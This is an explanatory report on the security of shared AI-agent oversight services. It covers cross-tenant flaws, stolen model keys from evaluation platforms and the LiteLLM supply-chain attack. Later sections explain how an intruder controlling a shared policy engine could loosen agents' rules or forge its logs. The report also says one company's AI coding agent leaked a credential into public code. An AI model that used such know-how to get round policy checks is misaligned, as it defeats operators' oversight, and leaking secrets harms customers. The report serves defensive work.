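Google patched the flaw between April and June 2026. Varonis advised customers to check their logs and custom code for signs of an attack, but it also found that Google's logging recorded almost nothing of one. A report of "no evidence of misuse" is therefore only weak evidence that no attack occurred.

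These flaws can still be severe, and many attackers would be satisfied with compromising a single bank. They differ from the LangSmith flaw in who can fix them and who else is exposed. AgentCore customers can write narrower roles for their agents today, whereas LangSmith customers could only wait for LangChain to fix the service credential.

### Why reports blur the two

Inconsistent use of "tenant" and "shared" causes some of the confusion. For example, "shared" describes both an environment in Dialogflow CX that held one customer's agents and an application in LangSmith's Agent Builder that held every customer's agents.

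One product can also face reports of both kinds of flaw within weeks. In August 2026, a month before the Reddit post, Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) described a Rovo flaw that could expose any data a user had permission to see if they clicked a malicious link. Atlassian had fixed it by then. The Hacker News (2026) covered that flaw alongside another one-click leak and said the risk was limited to what the signed-in victim could reach. These reports are easy to confuse with the Reddit post's cross-tenant claim if a reader remembers only that "Rovo leaked data".

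Whether a flaw exposes one company's data to another also depends on how the software is hosted. A headline about "a vulnerability in Dify" doesn't make that distinction. Dify's tracing flaw crossed between companies on Dify Cloud, but in a copy that one company runs for itself, the same code could expose only that company's own applications.

Confining an intruder to one AWS account keeps companies' agents separate only if each company has its own account. Suppose a supplier uses the same toolkit, with its default roles, to run many companies' agents in a single account. AWS has only one customer here, the supplier, so no boundary between AWS customers is crossed. But if the bank and the airline are both tenants of that supplier, an intruder in the airline's agent could read the memory of the bank's. Unit 42 doesn't report a case like this.

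Many of these findings come from companies that sell security products, which also gives them a commercial reason to use broad wording. Zafran's report on Dify introduces a new scanning feature, and Unit 42's article lists Palo Alto Networks products. The suppliers fixed or acknowledged most of the flaws, so the findings look solid, but the large numbers and dramatic names deserve more caution.

We can judge whether a flaw crossed tenants by where an attacker starts and whose data they end up with. It did if someone with only the airline's access, or a free account, could reach the bank's data, but it probably didn't if they first needed a foothold inside the bank.

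### The cases by cause

The two overly powerful credentials had the widest confirmed reach, since each worked on every tenant's agents or servers. Missing ownership checks usually exposed one application or document at a time, and the attacker first needed its identifier. No source reports misuse in any of these cases. LangChain, GitGuardian and Asana said they had found no sign of it, while most accounts of the other cases do not establish whether misuse occurred.

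| Cause | Case | Source | Crossed tenants? | Reach | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal functions ignored whose credential it was | LangSmith deployments | 0xn3va | Yes | Read and write access in any workspace | Same day |
| Hosting credential had too much power | Smithery | GitGuardian | Yes | Control of 3,243 applications | Two days |
| A user's entry could replace the identity set by the server | LangSmith Agent Builder | 0xn3va | Yes | Services connected by a chosen victim | Same day |
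| No check on which tenant owned the item | Dify tracing and document preview | Shani and Zaban | Yes, on Dify Cloud | New messages in an application; the start of a document | Complete six months after Zafran's first report |
| Internal service accepted unchecked input | Dify plugins | Shani and Zaban | Yes, on Dify Cloud | Mainly performance data | As above |
| Configuration mistakes in session isolation | Rovo, September 2026 | OffSeq | Reportedly | Running code in other tenants' sessions | Unknown |
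| Bug that Asana hasn't publicly explained | Asana tool server | UpGuard | Yes | About 1,000 customers | Offline on the day of discovery |
| No check on which user owned the file | Dify attachments | Shani and Zaban | No | Files within one tenant's applications | Complete six months after Zafran's first report |
| Default permissions were too broad | AgentCore starter toolkit | Unit 42 | No | Agents in one AWS account | Warning in the documentation |
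| Agents' code shared a privileged environment | Dialogflow CX | SC Media | No | Agents in one project | April to June 2026 |

### How common are these failures?

The table can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because researchers publish the flaws they find but rarely the services they examined without finding any. The table also depends on where they choose to look. Dify's code is public, and LangChain distributes software for customers who host LangSmith themselves. 0xn3va studied that software before testing the live service. A supplier that keeps all its software private is harder to examine, so its absence from the table is weak evidence that it keeps its tenants apart. One person found both LangSmith flaws, and the table might look quite different if that person had examined a competitor instead.

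The public CVE catalogue omits most of the isolation failures above. Dify's flaws have CVE numbers, which people who run their own copies can use to find out what to patch. When a supplier repairs a hosted service on its own servers, customers often have nothing to install, and the supplier may never request a number. The Hacker News found none for either of the August flaws in Rovo, though researchers had published both and one had earned a $6,000 reward.

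Suppliers know more than they publish. Atlassian received 1,018 bug reports through its reward programmes in the last quarter of 2025 and judged 267 valid, but these figures don't show how many involved separation between tenants. Probably most did not, because the totals cover many products and all sorts of bugs.

The list also lags behind events. GitGuardian waited four months after Smithery's repair before it published, so some flaws that suppliers fixed this autumn may not become public until 2027. The list also leans towards cases that ended without harm, because researchers who report a flaw privately usually give the supplier time to fix it before disclosing it to anyone else. An intruder who found the same flaw would have no reason to write it up. Actual intrusions, such as the breach at Braintrust, another monitoring and evaluation platform, generally become public only when the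 supplier detects them and tells its customers.

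## What is lost when a shared service holds everyone's keys and records?

Braintrust held keys belonging to many of its customers, so the intruder who got into one of its cloud accounts didn't need a fault in the separation between customers. If the bank and the airline each leave a key with the same supplier, an intruder in the supplier's systems may be able to take both, even if neither customer could see the other's.

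### Why suppliers end up holding so much

Evaluation platforms need keys because they call AI models themselves. Say the bank wants a second model to judge whether its complaints agent followed the refund policy. The platform has to call that model on the bank's behalf, so the bank gives the platform a key to its OpenAI or Anthropic account. Opik, an evaluation platform from Comet, works this way. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Opik's dashboard masks the key after a customer saves it, but the software keeps using it.

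This makes such a key harder to protect than a password. A service can store a scrambled version of a password, which is enough to check what a user types, and throw the original away. But it can't call a model with a scrambled key, so it has to keep the real key or a way to recover it.

The harm then depends on what the key gives access to. A key for grading mostly lets a thief run AI models at the bank's expense, while a gateway may also hold the key to the bank's payment system.

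Traces accumulate secrets without anyone deciding to store them. If an agent opens a settings file that contains a password, the password goes into the trace. The volumes are also large, with LangSmith handling nearly a billion events and tens of terabytes of data every day, according to Miggo Security.

### The Braintrust breach

After receiving a report of suspicious activity, Braintrust discovered on 4 May 2026 that an intruder had entered one of its AWS accounts. The intruder probably gained access to the keys that customers had stored for calling AI models. Braintrust locked the account, replaced its own internal secrets and emailed customers the next day, as SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports.

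Braintrust confirmed that the breach had affected one customer. Three more reported suspicious spikes in their use of AI models, which Braintrust was investigating with them. It had found no wider exposure by then, but it advised all customers to replace any organisation-level model keys they used with Braintrust and wrote to the administrators of every organisation with a stored key. It doesn't appear to have published the number of those organisations or a final account of its investigation.

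Only one customer is confirmed to have been harmed, but many more keys could have been stolen. Paganini (2026) points out in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* that a thief with a stolen key looks like the legitimate user. Customers notice a sudden jump in usage, but they could easily miss a thief who used each key a little. It's also possible that the intruder took only a few keys.

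Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that Braintrust had likely stored keys for companies such as Box, Cloudflare, Dropbox, Notion and Stripe. This is an informed guess about Braintrust's customers and doesn't show that any of those companies was a victim. Blasco also said that every evaluation, monitoring and gateway tool a company adopts "becomes a credential warehouse". This seems right, at least for tools that store their customers' keys.

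The bank has to revoke the old key at the model provider and create a new one, because the thief's copy would still work if the bank only deleted the key from Braintrust's settings page. Braintrust also planned to show when each stored key was last changed and by whom. That would help the bank confirm that it had replaced its keys, but it wouldn't have prevented the theft.

### More thefts in 2025 and 2026

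Between 24 and 26 October 2026, an intruder used a key from an inactive user account to enter some of Comet's internal test workspaces. The intruder then obtained 29 of Comet's keys for OpenAI and Anthropic through a flaw in Opik's settings. Based on a review of its access logs, Comet says the intruder took no customer keys or data. It learned of the intrusion from an AI provider that had noticed unusual activity.

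The stolen keys were all Comet's own, so no customer lost anything. But the account used to steal them had no administrator rights. According to Brinsa, Opik now requires users to re-enter a key whenever they change the model provider's address. Comet also removed the inactive account and checked every workspace for others like it.

Other suppliers that store AI keys also had security incidents in the autumn. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that 1.4% of users had keys at risk. On 30 October, after a security incident, the cloud hosting company Northflank told its customers to replace every secret they had stored with it. It later said that some had reported strangers using their AI keys, but it hadn't said how many customers were affected, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets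 After Breach* (2026). Thieves want these keys partly to run AI models at someone else's expense. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, connects this practice, known as LLM-jacking, with the series of break-ins.

Northflank told customers to assume the attackers had decrypted their stored settings. Decryption might have been harder if the customers had held the encryption keys themselves.

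The theft of tokens from Drift in August 2025 affected more organisations than any of these. Drift was a sales chatbot owned by the software company Salesloft, and many customers had let it read their accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep records about their own customers. Attackers stole the tokens that gave Drift this access and used them to copy data from many of those accounts. Google's threat researchers estimated that the theft had affected more than 700 organisations.

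Drift held standing access to many companies' data, as some oversight services do, though it didn't oversee agents. The attackers had many tokens, each of which opened only the account it was meant for, so they could reach many accounts without breaking Salesforce's separation between tenants.

### What a trace gives away

Miggo Security found the account-takeover flaw in LangSmith, CVE-2026-25750, and reported it on 1 December 2025. LangSmith Studio, where developers test agents, could be set to send its requests to a different server, and it didn't check that the server was trusted. If a signed-in user followed a malicious link, Studio could therefore send an attacker the token that proved the user's identity.

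The attacker could then do whatever that user could do in the workspace. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-25750* rates the flaw's severity 8.1 out of 10 and notes that a stolen token expired after five minutes, although an attacker could trick the same person again. Unlike LangSmith's cross-tenant flaws, this one required the attacker to trick someone inside the target company.

According to Miggo Security, the tool calls recorded in traces can include the exact queries an agent sent to an internal database and the records that came back. Traces can also include the agent's standing instructions and, for a coding agent, the company's source code. Besides account histories, an intruder reading the bank's traces might see the wording of the refund policy given to the agent and the names of the database tables, which would help in planning another attack.

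The intruder could also delete whole projects. LangChain's advisory of 7 January 2026 reported no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

Miggo Security gives two dates for the repair of LangSmith Cloud, the hosted service. In its summary, LangChain fixed the cloud service by 15 December and released a patch for customers who host LangSmith themselves on 20 December. A later line gives 20 December for the cloud too. HEAL Security also gives 15 December for the cloud, but it draws on Miggo's account, so it adds little evidence. The earlier date is still more likely, because the summary clearly separates the two repairs and Miggo could easily have used the patch date by mistake in the later line.

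A breach at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, showed in practice the danger in traces. Fireworks discovered the breach on 6 October 2026. Investigators concluded that a well-known criminal group had taken billing information and secrets from a "limited number of customer accounts" (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). A second break-in later that month, through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines, affected more customer data.

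The coding-tool company Cursor had given its supplier Fireworks a key to a store of old traces from Cursor's coding agents. The key exposed these traces to an attacker, and some contained working credentials that nobody had removed. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the credentials led to a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in Cursor's copy of an extension marketplace, where Cursor's own users might install it.

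Notion, which makes workplace software, was another Fireworks customer. The attackers reached chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most of the transcripts couldn't be linked to anyone (Arghire, 2026, *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*). Notion later reported that the breach had also exposed keys for outside services (Gonzales, 2026, *Notion Breach Fallout*), and a transcript can contain a working key even if it can't be linked to anyone.

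Suppliers also make copies of customer data that customers may not know about. Together AI, another company that runs models for customers, had saved samples of their prompts from June and July 2026 for testing. In November, it disclosed that an outsider had obtained some of these prompts (Together AI, *Security event*, 2026). *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that one of the company's AI coding agents had put a credential for the private store holding the samples into public code. Even perfect separation between customers in the main service would not have protected that copy.

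Five of the leaked credentials were decoys that security researchers had planted. Around the same time, HD Moore's team at the security company Dragos was running a large test of similar decoys. From July to November, the team sent popular AI services about two million prompts, each containing a unique fake secret such as a password or a cloud key. The team controlled the systems that the secrets pointed to, so any attempt to use one would show which supplier had leaked it (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*).

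Attackers had broken into at least three of the suppliers, one as early as mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Dragos* that some prompts leaked even though the request had asked the supplier to keep no data. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many model suppliers, then removed three suppliers from its platform and stopped listing 125 connections as keeping no data.

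These suppliers run models and don't oversee agents, so the findings don't give a breach rate for oversight services. But the findings are another reason to be cautious when a supplier reports no sign of an intrusion. To help detect leaks, the bank could plant a fake credential in its traces at each supplier. An attempt to use one would be good evidence of a leak, but a lack of attempts wouldn't prove that the traces were safe.

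### LiteLLM and the copies that customers ran themselves

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway for calling many companies' AI models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two poisoned releases of it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library where programmers download software. The releases collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets from any computer that ran them. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM's developers believe the attack began with an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner they used when building the software.

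Most victims ran the software on their own machines and lost the secrets stored there; no shared database leaked. The hosted service, LiteLLM Cloud, was not affected, and neither were companies using LiteLLM's official ready-made package. Both used set versions of the software they depended on instead of fetching the newest release automatically. Companies that leave a shared service can therefore still be exposed through shared software, though the case doesn't prove that hosted gateways are safer, since a company running its own copy could have taken the same precaution.

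Some victims may not have known that they used LiteLLM. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) notes that LiteLLM could be installed as a component of other tools, including Arize Phoenix, which monitors AI applications.

ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* reports that the security company CloudSEK counted more than 2,500 exposed organisations but stressed that exposure doesn't prove anyone was compromised. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* adds CloudSEK's figure of more than 430,000 "pipelines", the automated systems that build and test software.

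The second figure is probably a count of files. Another company, Hudson Rock, examined an archive of the stolen material and found 433,909 files linked to 2,488 business domains, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. Only 118,829 of the files were dumps from build machines. One organisation can account for thousands of files, so the larger number is weak evidence of how many organisations were hit.

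SOCRadar analysed records for 2,188 organisations, compared with CloudSEK's total of "more than 2,500", and attributes the difference to records that lacked clear identifying details. For 2,085 of these organisations, the attackers were already collecting data before the poisoned LiteLLM releases appeared on 24 March, mostly because they had poisoned Trivy five days earlier. LiteLLM can therefore have been the first point of exposure for at most 103 of them. CloudSEK's total is a reasonable estimate for the whole campaign, but it greatly overstates how many organisations the data ties to LiteLLM alone.

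SOCRadar also writes that 40 minutes on PyPI led to hundreds of thousands of installations. But its own figure of 3.4 million downloads a day works out to about 94,000 in 40 minutes, and many of those would have been for an older version.

Mercor, which recruits experts to help AI companies train their models, was one confirmed victim. In its closing statement in June, Mercor (2026) said the attack had exposed sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It called the effect on customers very limited and said no employee data was involved. Mercor gave no numbers, and even 1% of five million would be 50,000 people. It now checks all the outside software it depends on and regularly replaces its keys.

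Attackers poisoned LiteLLM again in October, using a key the company had accidentally published in May. It was the master key to an internal tool that ran the company's AI agents. LiteLLM removed the file containing the key but never revoked the key itself, and an attacker used it to get control of LiteLLM's code. Users downloaded the poisoned release about 49,000 times in roughly two hours, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

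Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen AWS credentials could run. As of late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from this second attack.

### An evaluator trusted by several AI companies

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, holds a different kind of secret. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first *Frontier Risk Report*, along with nonpublic information about how the companies use them. A thief who got into METR's most sensitive systems could learn about several competitors at once, even though METR isn't a rented service with thousands of tenants.

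In August METR (2026) published an account of two security incidents. The first began in March, when a researcher with no access to sensitive material ran agents on a personal cloud server. The server was meant to require sign-in, but the application failed in a way that silently turned off the check, leaving the server exposed to the internet for several days. An attacker took a key for public AI models and used it for three weeks, running up about $600,000 of usage.

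The theft cost METR nothing, because the model's developer had given it the credits for free. Nobody noticed partly because there was no bill to limit spending, and that kind of key couldn't be capped at the time. METR's staff were also used to large experiments and spurious error messages. A smaller company would probably have noticed sooner, since $600,000 over three weeks is nearly $29,000 a day.

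In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to advanced models. Separately, METR's public website for viewing agents' transcripts had a bug that could have let an outsider read unpublished transcripts. The site's database was supposed to exclude transcripts from sensitive models, but it accidentally included some.

In February, METR (2026) had described an evaluation platform that let researchers see transcripts only from models they had permission to use. That control couldn't protect transcripts that ended up in another database. An outside researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the faulty function offline and paid a reward.

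The hackers had tried the same part of the website in passing. METR thinks they are highly unlikely to have taken any sensitive transcripts, because they would have had to find the bug, locate the right transcripts and download them without triggering an error message. The evidence seems good, although it comes from METR's own investigation with its security consultants. But METR had switched the function off soon after the tip, then turned it back on a few days later without noticing the bug.

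METR has since separated its public applications from its internal systems, given its credentials shorter lifetimes and fewer permissions, and added spending alerts where it can. It deserves some credit for publishing the less flattering details, which make its account far more useful than most breach notices.

### Keys that expire and open less

A stolen key is less useful to an attacker if it soon stops working. Trend Micro (2026) recommends getting rid of long-lived secrets on hosting platforms and designing systems on the assumption that the provider will be breached.

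Key expiry doesn't help much while an attacker still controls the supplier's systems, because the attacker can take each new key as it arrives. A program can also copy many traces in five minutes, which is how long a stolen LangSmith token lasted.

Limiting what each key can do and where it works also helps. Uber had built a cloud environment for its supplier Fireworks, and an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials there to read driver's licence data without setting off Uber's alerts. David advises companies to restrict every key they give a supplier to certain actions and networks, and to practise cutting a supplier off quickly. A key that worked only from Braintrust's network addresses would be useless on a thief's computer, though an intruder operating from inside Braintrust could still use it.

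The bank should also give each supplier a separate key. If one supplier has a breach, the bank can revoke that key without stopping agents that depend on other suppliers. Unusual activity on a key also suggests which supplier leaked it. Revoking a leaked key promptly matters more than hiding it. LiteLLM removed the exposed file in May but left the key working. SOCRadar traces the March campaign to credentials that Trivy's maker had replaced without fully shutting the attacker out.

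### Spending alerts

An alert on spending is easy to set up and catches a common kind of theft, in which the thief uses models at the customer's expense. Unusual usage was the first sign of trouble for three Braintrust customers. Each key should have its own alert, because a thief's usage could go unnoticed in the bank's total spending, as it did among METR's large experiments. A hard limit stops the loss automatically, but it can also stop the bank's agents or their graders on a busy day, so the bank may prefer alerts on essential keys and limits on the rest.

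Neither does anything about a thief who only reads. Someone copying the bank's traces runs no models, and the bill stays the same.

### Removing sensitive data before it is logged

The bank can protect traces best by keeping secrets out of them. It could remove passwords and keys, and replace each account number with a code that only the bank can match to a customer. If it does this on its own machines before sending anything, the supplier holds less sensitive data that could leak. Miggo Security recommends the same approach and warns customers against relying only on the supplier's defences.

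The filters can also fail. LangSmith has a setting that hides a model's output from the trace, but for a time it missed output that arrived in small pieces, which is how many chatbots display their replies. Customers who had turned the setting on were still storing the full text of that output. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41182* (April 2026) lists a fix in version 0.5.19 of LangSmith's software for developers. The bank could catch such a fault by sending a made-up account number through its agent and searching the stored trace for it.

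Investigators may later need the data that was removed. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, a trace with every account number blacked out won't show whose money moved. Replacing each account number with a consistent code avoids most of this problem, as long as the bank keeps the list that matches codes to customers somewhere its monitoring supplier can't reach.

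## When does a shared policy engine put every customer at risk at once?

Keeping account numbers out of traces limits what a thief can learn from the bank's supplier, but it doesn't stop an intruder who can change the bank's rules.

### Reading the rules and changing them

A fraudster who can read the bank's rules but not change them could keep every false claim below the $500 limit. But the policy engine would still enforce that limit and the ban on refunds to frozen accounts.

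Someone who can write to the policy engine can permit refunds that the bank meant to block, forbid refunds that it meant to allow, or stop the engine from recording its decisions. If the same access works for every tenant, they can do all this to the airline too.

The bank would notice a ban on refunds quickly, because customers would complain, but it could easily miss a looser refund rule. No money goes out under a looser rule until an agent requests a refund, but that is only a small obstacle when the agent takes complaints from the public.

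Dashboards may not reveal the change either. Microsoft publishes the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that companies run themselves to add policy checks to agents. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives the example of a developer who connects the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load any rules. The dashboard shows the agent as "governed", but the engine allows everything. The dashboard might look the same if an intruder removed the rules. By contrast, if the engine hits an error during a check, it refuses the action.

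### A standard from 1972

The US Air Force faced an early version of this problem when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Separate computers were expensive, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) estimated that the proposed research might cut the cost of running systems with classified data by 20 to 40 percent. The usual defences kept outsiders away from the machine but did little against a malicious user with a legitimate account. The airline would be in the same position as that user if it attacked the bank through their common supplier.

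Anderson recommended a reference monitor, which checks attempts to use a program, data or a device against a list of what the user may do. The monitor must check every attempt, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to test completely.

Commercial systems of the time failed this standard. On one Honeywell computer, the hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but it turned that check off for most of the work the operating system did for the program. The operating system couldn't be relied on to do the checking instead, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Several test teams had already broken into it.

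### How a hosted engine measures up

A hosted policy engine can check every action only if the tools refuse anything it hasn't approved, as they do in Fatmi's design. The rules can also leave gaps. For example, a rule that identifies a tool by name will miss the same tool under a different name. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* recommends refusing any action that no rule explicitly permits.

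Sharing an engine can also create a gap if the supplier's support staff have tools for repairing customers' settings that bypass the check on customers' requests. Anderson argued that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security system and has to meet the same requirements. By that standard, the supplier's support tools need as much protection as the engine.

Hosting a policy engine with a supplier helps protect it from tampering by the agent. According to Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for the toolkit, a compromised agent could alter the facts used in a check if the software that supplies them runs in the same process as the agent. For high-security uses, the specification recommends running the check in a separate process or signing the facts. A hosted engine is already separate from the agent, but the supplier's control plane is designed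 to change the engine's rules, so anyone who takes over the supplier's administration could change them too.

The size requirement is the hardest to meet. The part that checks a request against the rules can be fairly small, and AWS's Greenlight can prove some things about the rules. But each decision also depends on the sign-in system, the database of rules and the software that installs updates, none of which the bank can normally inspect.

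Anderson warned that if the manufacturer maintained the software, nobody could guarantee that it contained no "trap doors", meaning hidden ways around the controls. Anderson proposed putting the security functions in one or a few modules, written in a secure environment by people with full clearance. The bank is unlikely to get that from a commercial supplier.

A central check is still worth having. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports a 26.67% policy violation rate for agents that had only written safety instructions, in a test with 45 hostile prompts and 15 ordinary ones. AWS's *Architect for multi-tenancy and control* recommends centralised policy engines for agents that serve many tenants. Anderson also wanted the security functions in one place. The danger depends on how many customers a single change to the central engine can affect.

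### When a global rule conflicts with the bank's

A shared engine becomes riskier if some of its rules apply to every tenant. Microsoft's toolkit has four levels of rules, from broadest to most specific: global, tenant, organisation and agent. In Microsoft's examples, all four levels belong to one company, and a "tenant" can be a single team. But a supplier could run a similar engine for the bank and the airline, putting its own rules at the global level and each customer's rules at the tenant level.

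The engine would need a way to settle conflicts between rules. Microsoft offers four: any deny rule wins, any allow rule wins, the highest-priority rule wins, or the most specific rule wins. *Conditional Policies* applies them to a case where a security team bans agents from sending email but a support team needs its agent to send it. The same methods work for conflicts over refunds.

The supplier might forbid all refunds during a fraud scare, while the bank permits refunds below $500. In a separate case, the supplier might permit refunds of up to $1,000, while the bank explicitly forbids refunds of $500 or more.

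| How the engine settles conflicts | $40 refund: supplier forbids, bank permits | $700 refund: supplier permits, bank forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Any deny wins | Refused | Refused |
| Any allow wins | Allowed | Allowed |
| Highest priority wins | Depends on the priority numbers | Depends on the priority numbers |
| Most specific wins | Allowed | Refused |

Suppose an intruder controls only the global rules. If a single deny overrides every allow, the intruder can stop refunds at every tenant but can't get past the bank's explicit ban on large ones. If a single allow overrides every deny, the intruder can lift that ban but can't block refunds that the bank permits.

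Letting the highest-priority rule win, which is the toolkit's default, is worse because the intruder may be able to do both by giving the global rules higher numbers than any tenant's. Ties are also unreliable. In the email example, both rules had a priority of 90, and the ban won only because it came first in the list.

If the most specific rule wins, the bank has the most control over its own refunds, and the global rules decide only the cases that the bank's rules don't cover.

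Products differ in how they handle conflicting rules. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a system that applies a project's rule before the broader rule for its group. In Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies*, a matching "forbid" rule always takes precedence, as it does in Cedar.

Cedar's approach does not, however, protect a limit that exists only because no rule permits more. In the original refund example, the engine refused the $700 refund for that reason. If the engine evaluated the supplier's $1,000 permit together with the bank's original rules, the refund would go through. The bank should therefore write a forbid rule for any limit it must keep.

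Microsoft's toolkit also lets companies stack policies in layers. In its *Policy Composition*, a company's security chief writes the top layer, a platform team adds controls for all agents, and an application team adds its own rules, including manager approval for refunds over $500. Lower layers can't weaken a ban set in a higher layer, and changes to the top layer reach every agent automatically.

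This is a sensible way to run one company. Without it, teams might copy the same rules into 50 agents' settings, and one team could leave out the rule that protects personal data. But the automatic updates would spread an intruder's rule just as efficiently. If a supplier used such layers for its customers, the bank would have to wait for the supplier to remove a malicious ban on refunds, because editing its own rules wouldn't undo it.

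The draft specification isn't entirely consistent about bans. It states in one place that a deny from any source blocks an action, but its default method for settling conflicts lets a higher-priority permit override a deny. A company that relies on bans should explicitly choose "any deny wins", as Microsoft does in its layered example.

None of these methods helps if the intruder can edit the bank's own rules or change how the engine settles conflicts.

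### An administrator role with too much reach

Suppliers and customers limit who can change settings by giving administrators different roles. These limits can fail too. In April 2026 Microsoft fixed a role in Entra, its identity service, that had much wider powers than its name suggested.

Microsoft's documentation limited the Agent ID Administrator role to managing agents' identities and other objects related to agents. According to *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, by the security company Silverfort, someone with only this role could also take over the identities of ordinary applications in the same tenant. Applications use these identities, called service principals, to sign in and access data. Some have sweeping powers, and Silverfort demonstrated taking over one that held the Global Administrator role.

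Entra builds agent identities on the same kind of object as application identities. Silverfort thinks the permission check didn't properly distinguish between them. Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March, and Microsoft finished rolling out the fix on 9 April. The role can no longer change the owners of non-agent identities.

"Tenant Takeover" in the full title of ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026) refers to control of the one tenant where the attacker already had the role, not to a cross-tenant attack. Someone with the role at the bank might have taken over the bank's other applications, but not the airline's. Silverfort also tried to use the role on application objects, the definitions that several tenants can share, but Entra blocked the attempt.

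Few companies were using the role when Silverfort looked, so the immediate risk was probably limited. But about 99% of the tenants it examined had at least one privileged service principal, and slightly more than half used agent identities. These tenants were Silverfort's own customers and may not be typical.

The flaw is still a useful warning for shared oversight services, because they also add agent features to older permission systems. Entra's administration pages didn't mark the role as privileged, although the documentation did, so a company might have assigned it with too little scrutiny. Silverfort also points out that the ownership changes could look like normal administration. A similar mistake in a role covering all of a supplier's customers could expose them all.

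An attacker who steals a signing key that all tenants share can achieve the same effect without an administrator role. Attackers did something similar in 2023, when they used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge sign-in tokens.

### Kaseya and the trusted management tool

Kaseya makes VSA, a tool that IT firms use to manage their clients' computers from one place. On 2 July 2021 attackers took over VSA servers and used them to install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

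According to Kaseya's incident report, quoted by TechTarget, the attackers used previously unknown flaws to get past the sign-in, then delivered the ransomware through VSA's standard functions. Kaseya found no evidence that they had altered its source code.

The attackers used the VSA software much as an administrator would, so confirming that the software was genuine wouldn't have revealed the attack. An intruder who loosened a rule through a policy engine's ordinary settings would also leave its code unchanged, so checking the code wouldn't reveal the change.

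The attack affected about 50 of Kaseya's 35,000 customers, or roughly 0.14%, according to ITPro's *Up to 1,500 organizations compromised in Kaseya ransomware attack*. But many of those customers managed computers for other businesses, and Kaseya believed the attack had reached fewer than 1,500 businesses through them, or up to about 30 for each affected customer. These are Kaseya's own figures, published within days of an attack that it said had "limited impact", so they may be too low.

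CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*, guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, says that the attackers exploited the version of VSA that customers ran on their own servers. Kaseya reported no evidence that they had compromised customers of its hosted version, so this wasn't a case of one hosted service failing for everyone. Each IT firm's server was a single point of compromise, meaning that taking it over gave the attackers power over everyone who depended on it. Flaws in the common software let them repeat the attack at one firm after another.

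Kaseya also shut down its hosted servers on 2 July as a precaution and did not begin restoring service until 11 July, so customers who had escaped the attack lost the tool for more than a week.

A policy engine can only allow or refuse what agents request, so it has less direct power than VSA, which could install software on clients' computers. A shared gateway that holds the keys to customers' tools is more like VSA, because someone who controlled it might be able to use those tools without waiting for an agent to request it.

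A supplier's update channel can also put all its customers at risk. If every customer receives new rules or software through the same channel, an intruder who controls it can reach them all at once. Separate permissions for each customer's administrators wouldn't help, because the customers' systems would accept the intruder's changes as a normal update from the supplier.

The Kaseya attack shows that attackers will turn a trusted management tool against the businesses that depend on it. There is less evidence of attackers using AI agents' policies this way. The flaw in LangSmith's hosted agents gave write access in any workspace, but LangChain found no sign of misuse. The harm reported at Braintrust and Fireworks was mainly theft of keys and data. Microsoft lists altered policies and audit logs among the threats to its toolkit, but doesn't present them as incidents. An attack on many customers'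 policies is technically plausible and worth guarding against, but these cases don't show that one has happened or how likely it is.

### Logs kept by the component that decides

An intruder who changes the rules will probably want to hide the change, which is easier if the same component makes the decisions and keeps the log. In Fatmi's test set-up, a single process did both.

Each entry in that log contained a code calculated from the entry before it, an arrangement called a hash chain. If someone alters an old entry, the codes no longer match. This protects well against someone who can change only the stored log. But an intruder who controls the whole process could leave out new decisions, or record an unauthorised approval as a normal one, without breaking the chain. They might also recalculate the entire chain, unless someone else had kept a copy of the earlier codes.

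Even an accurate log may not show whether a payment went through. The logs in Microsoft's toolkit record what an agent tried to do and whether the engine allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. If the engine approved a $40 refund and the payment system then rejected it, the log would still show the refund as approved.

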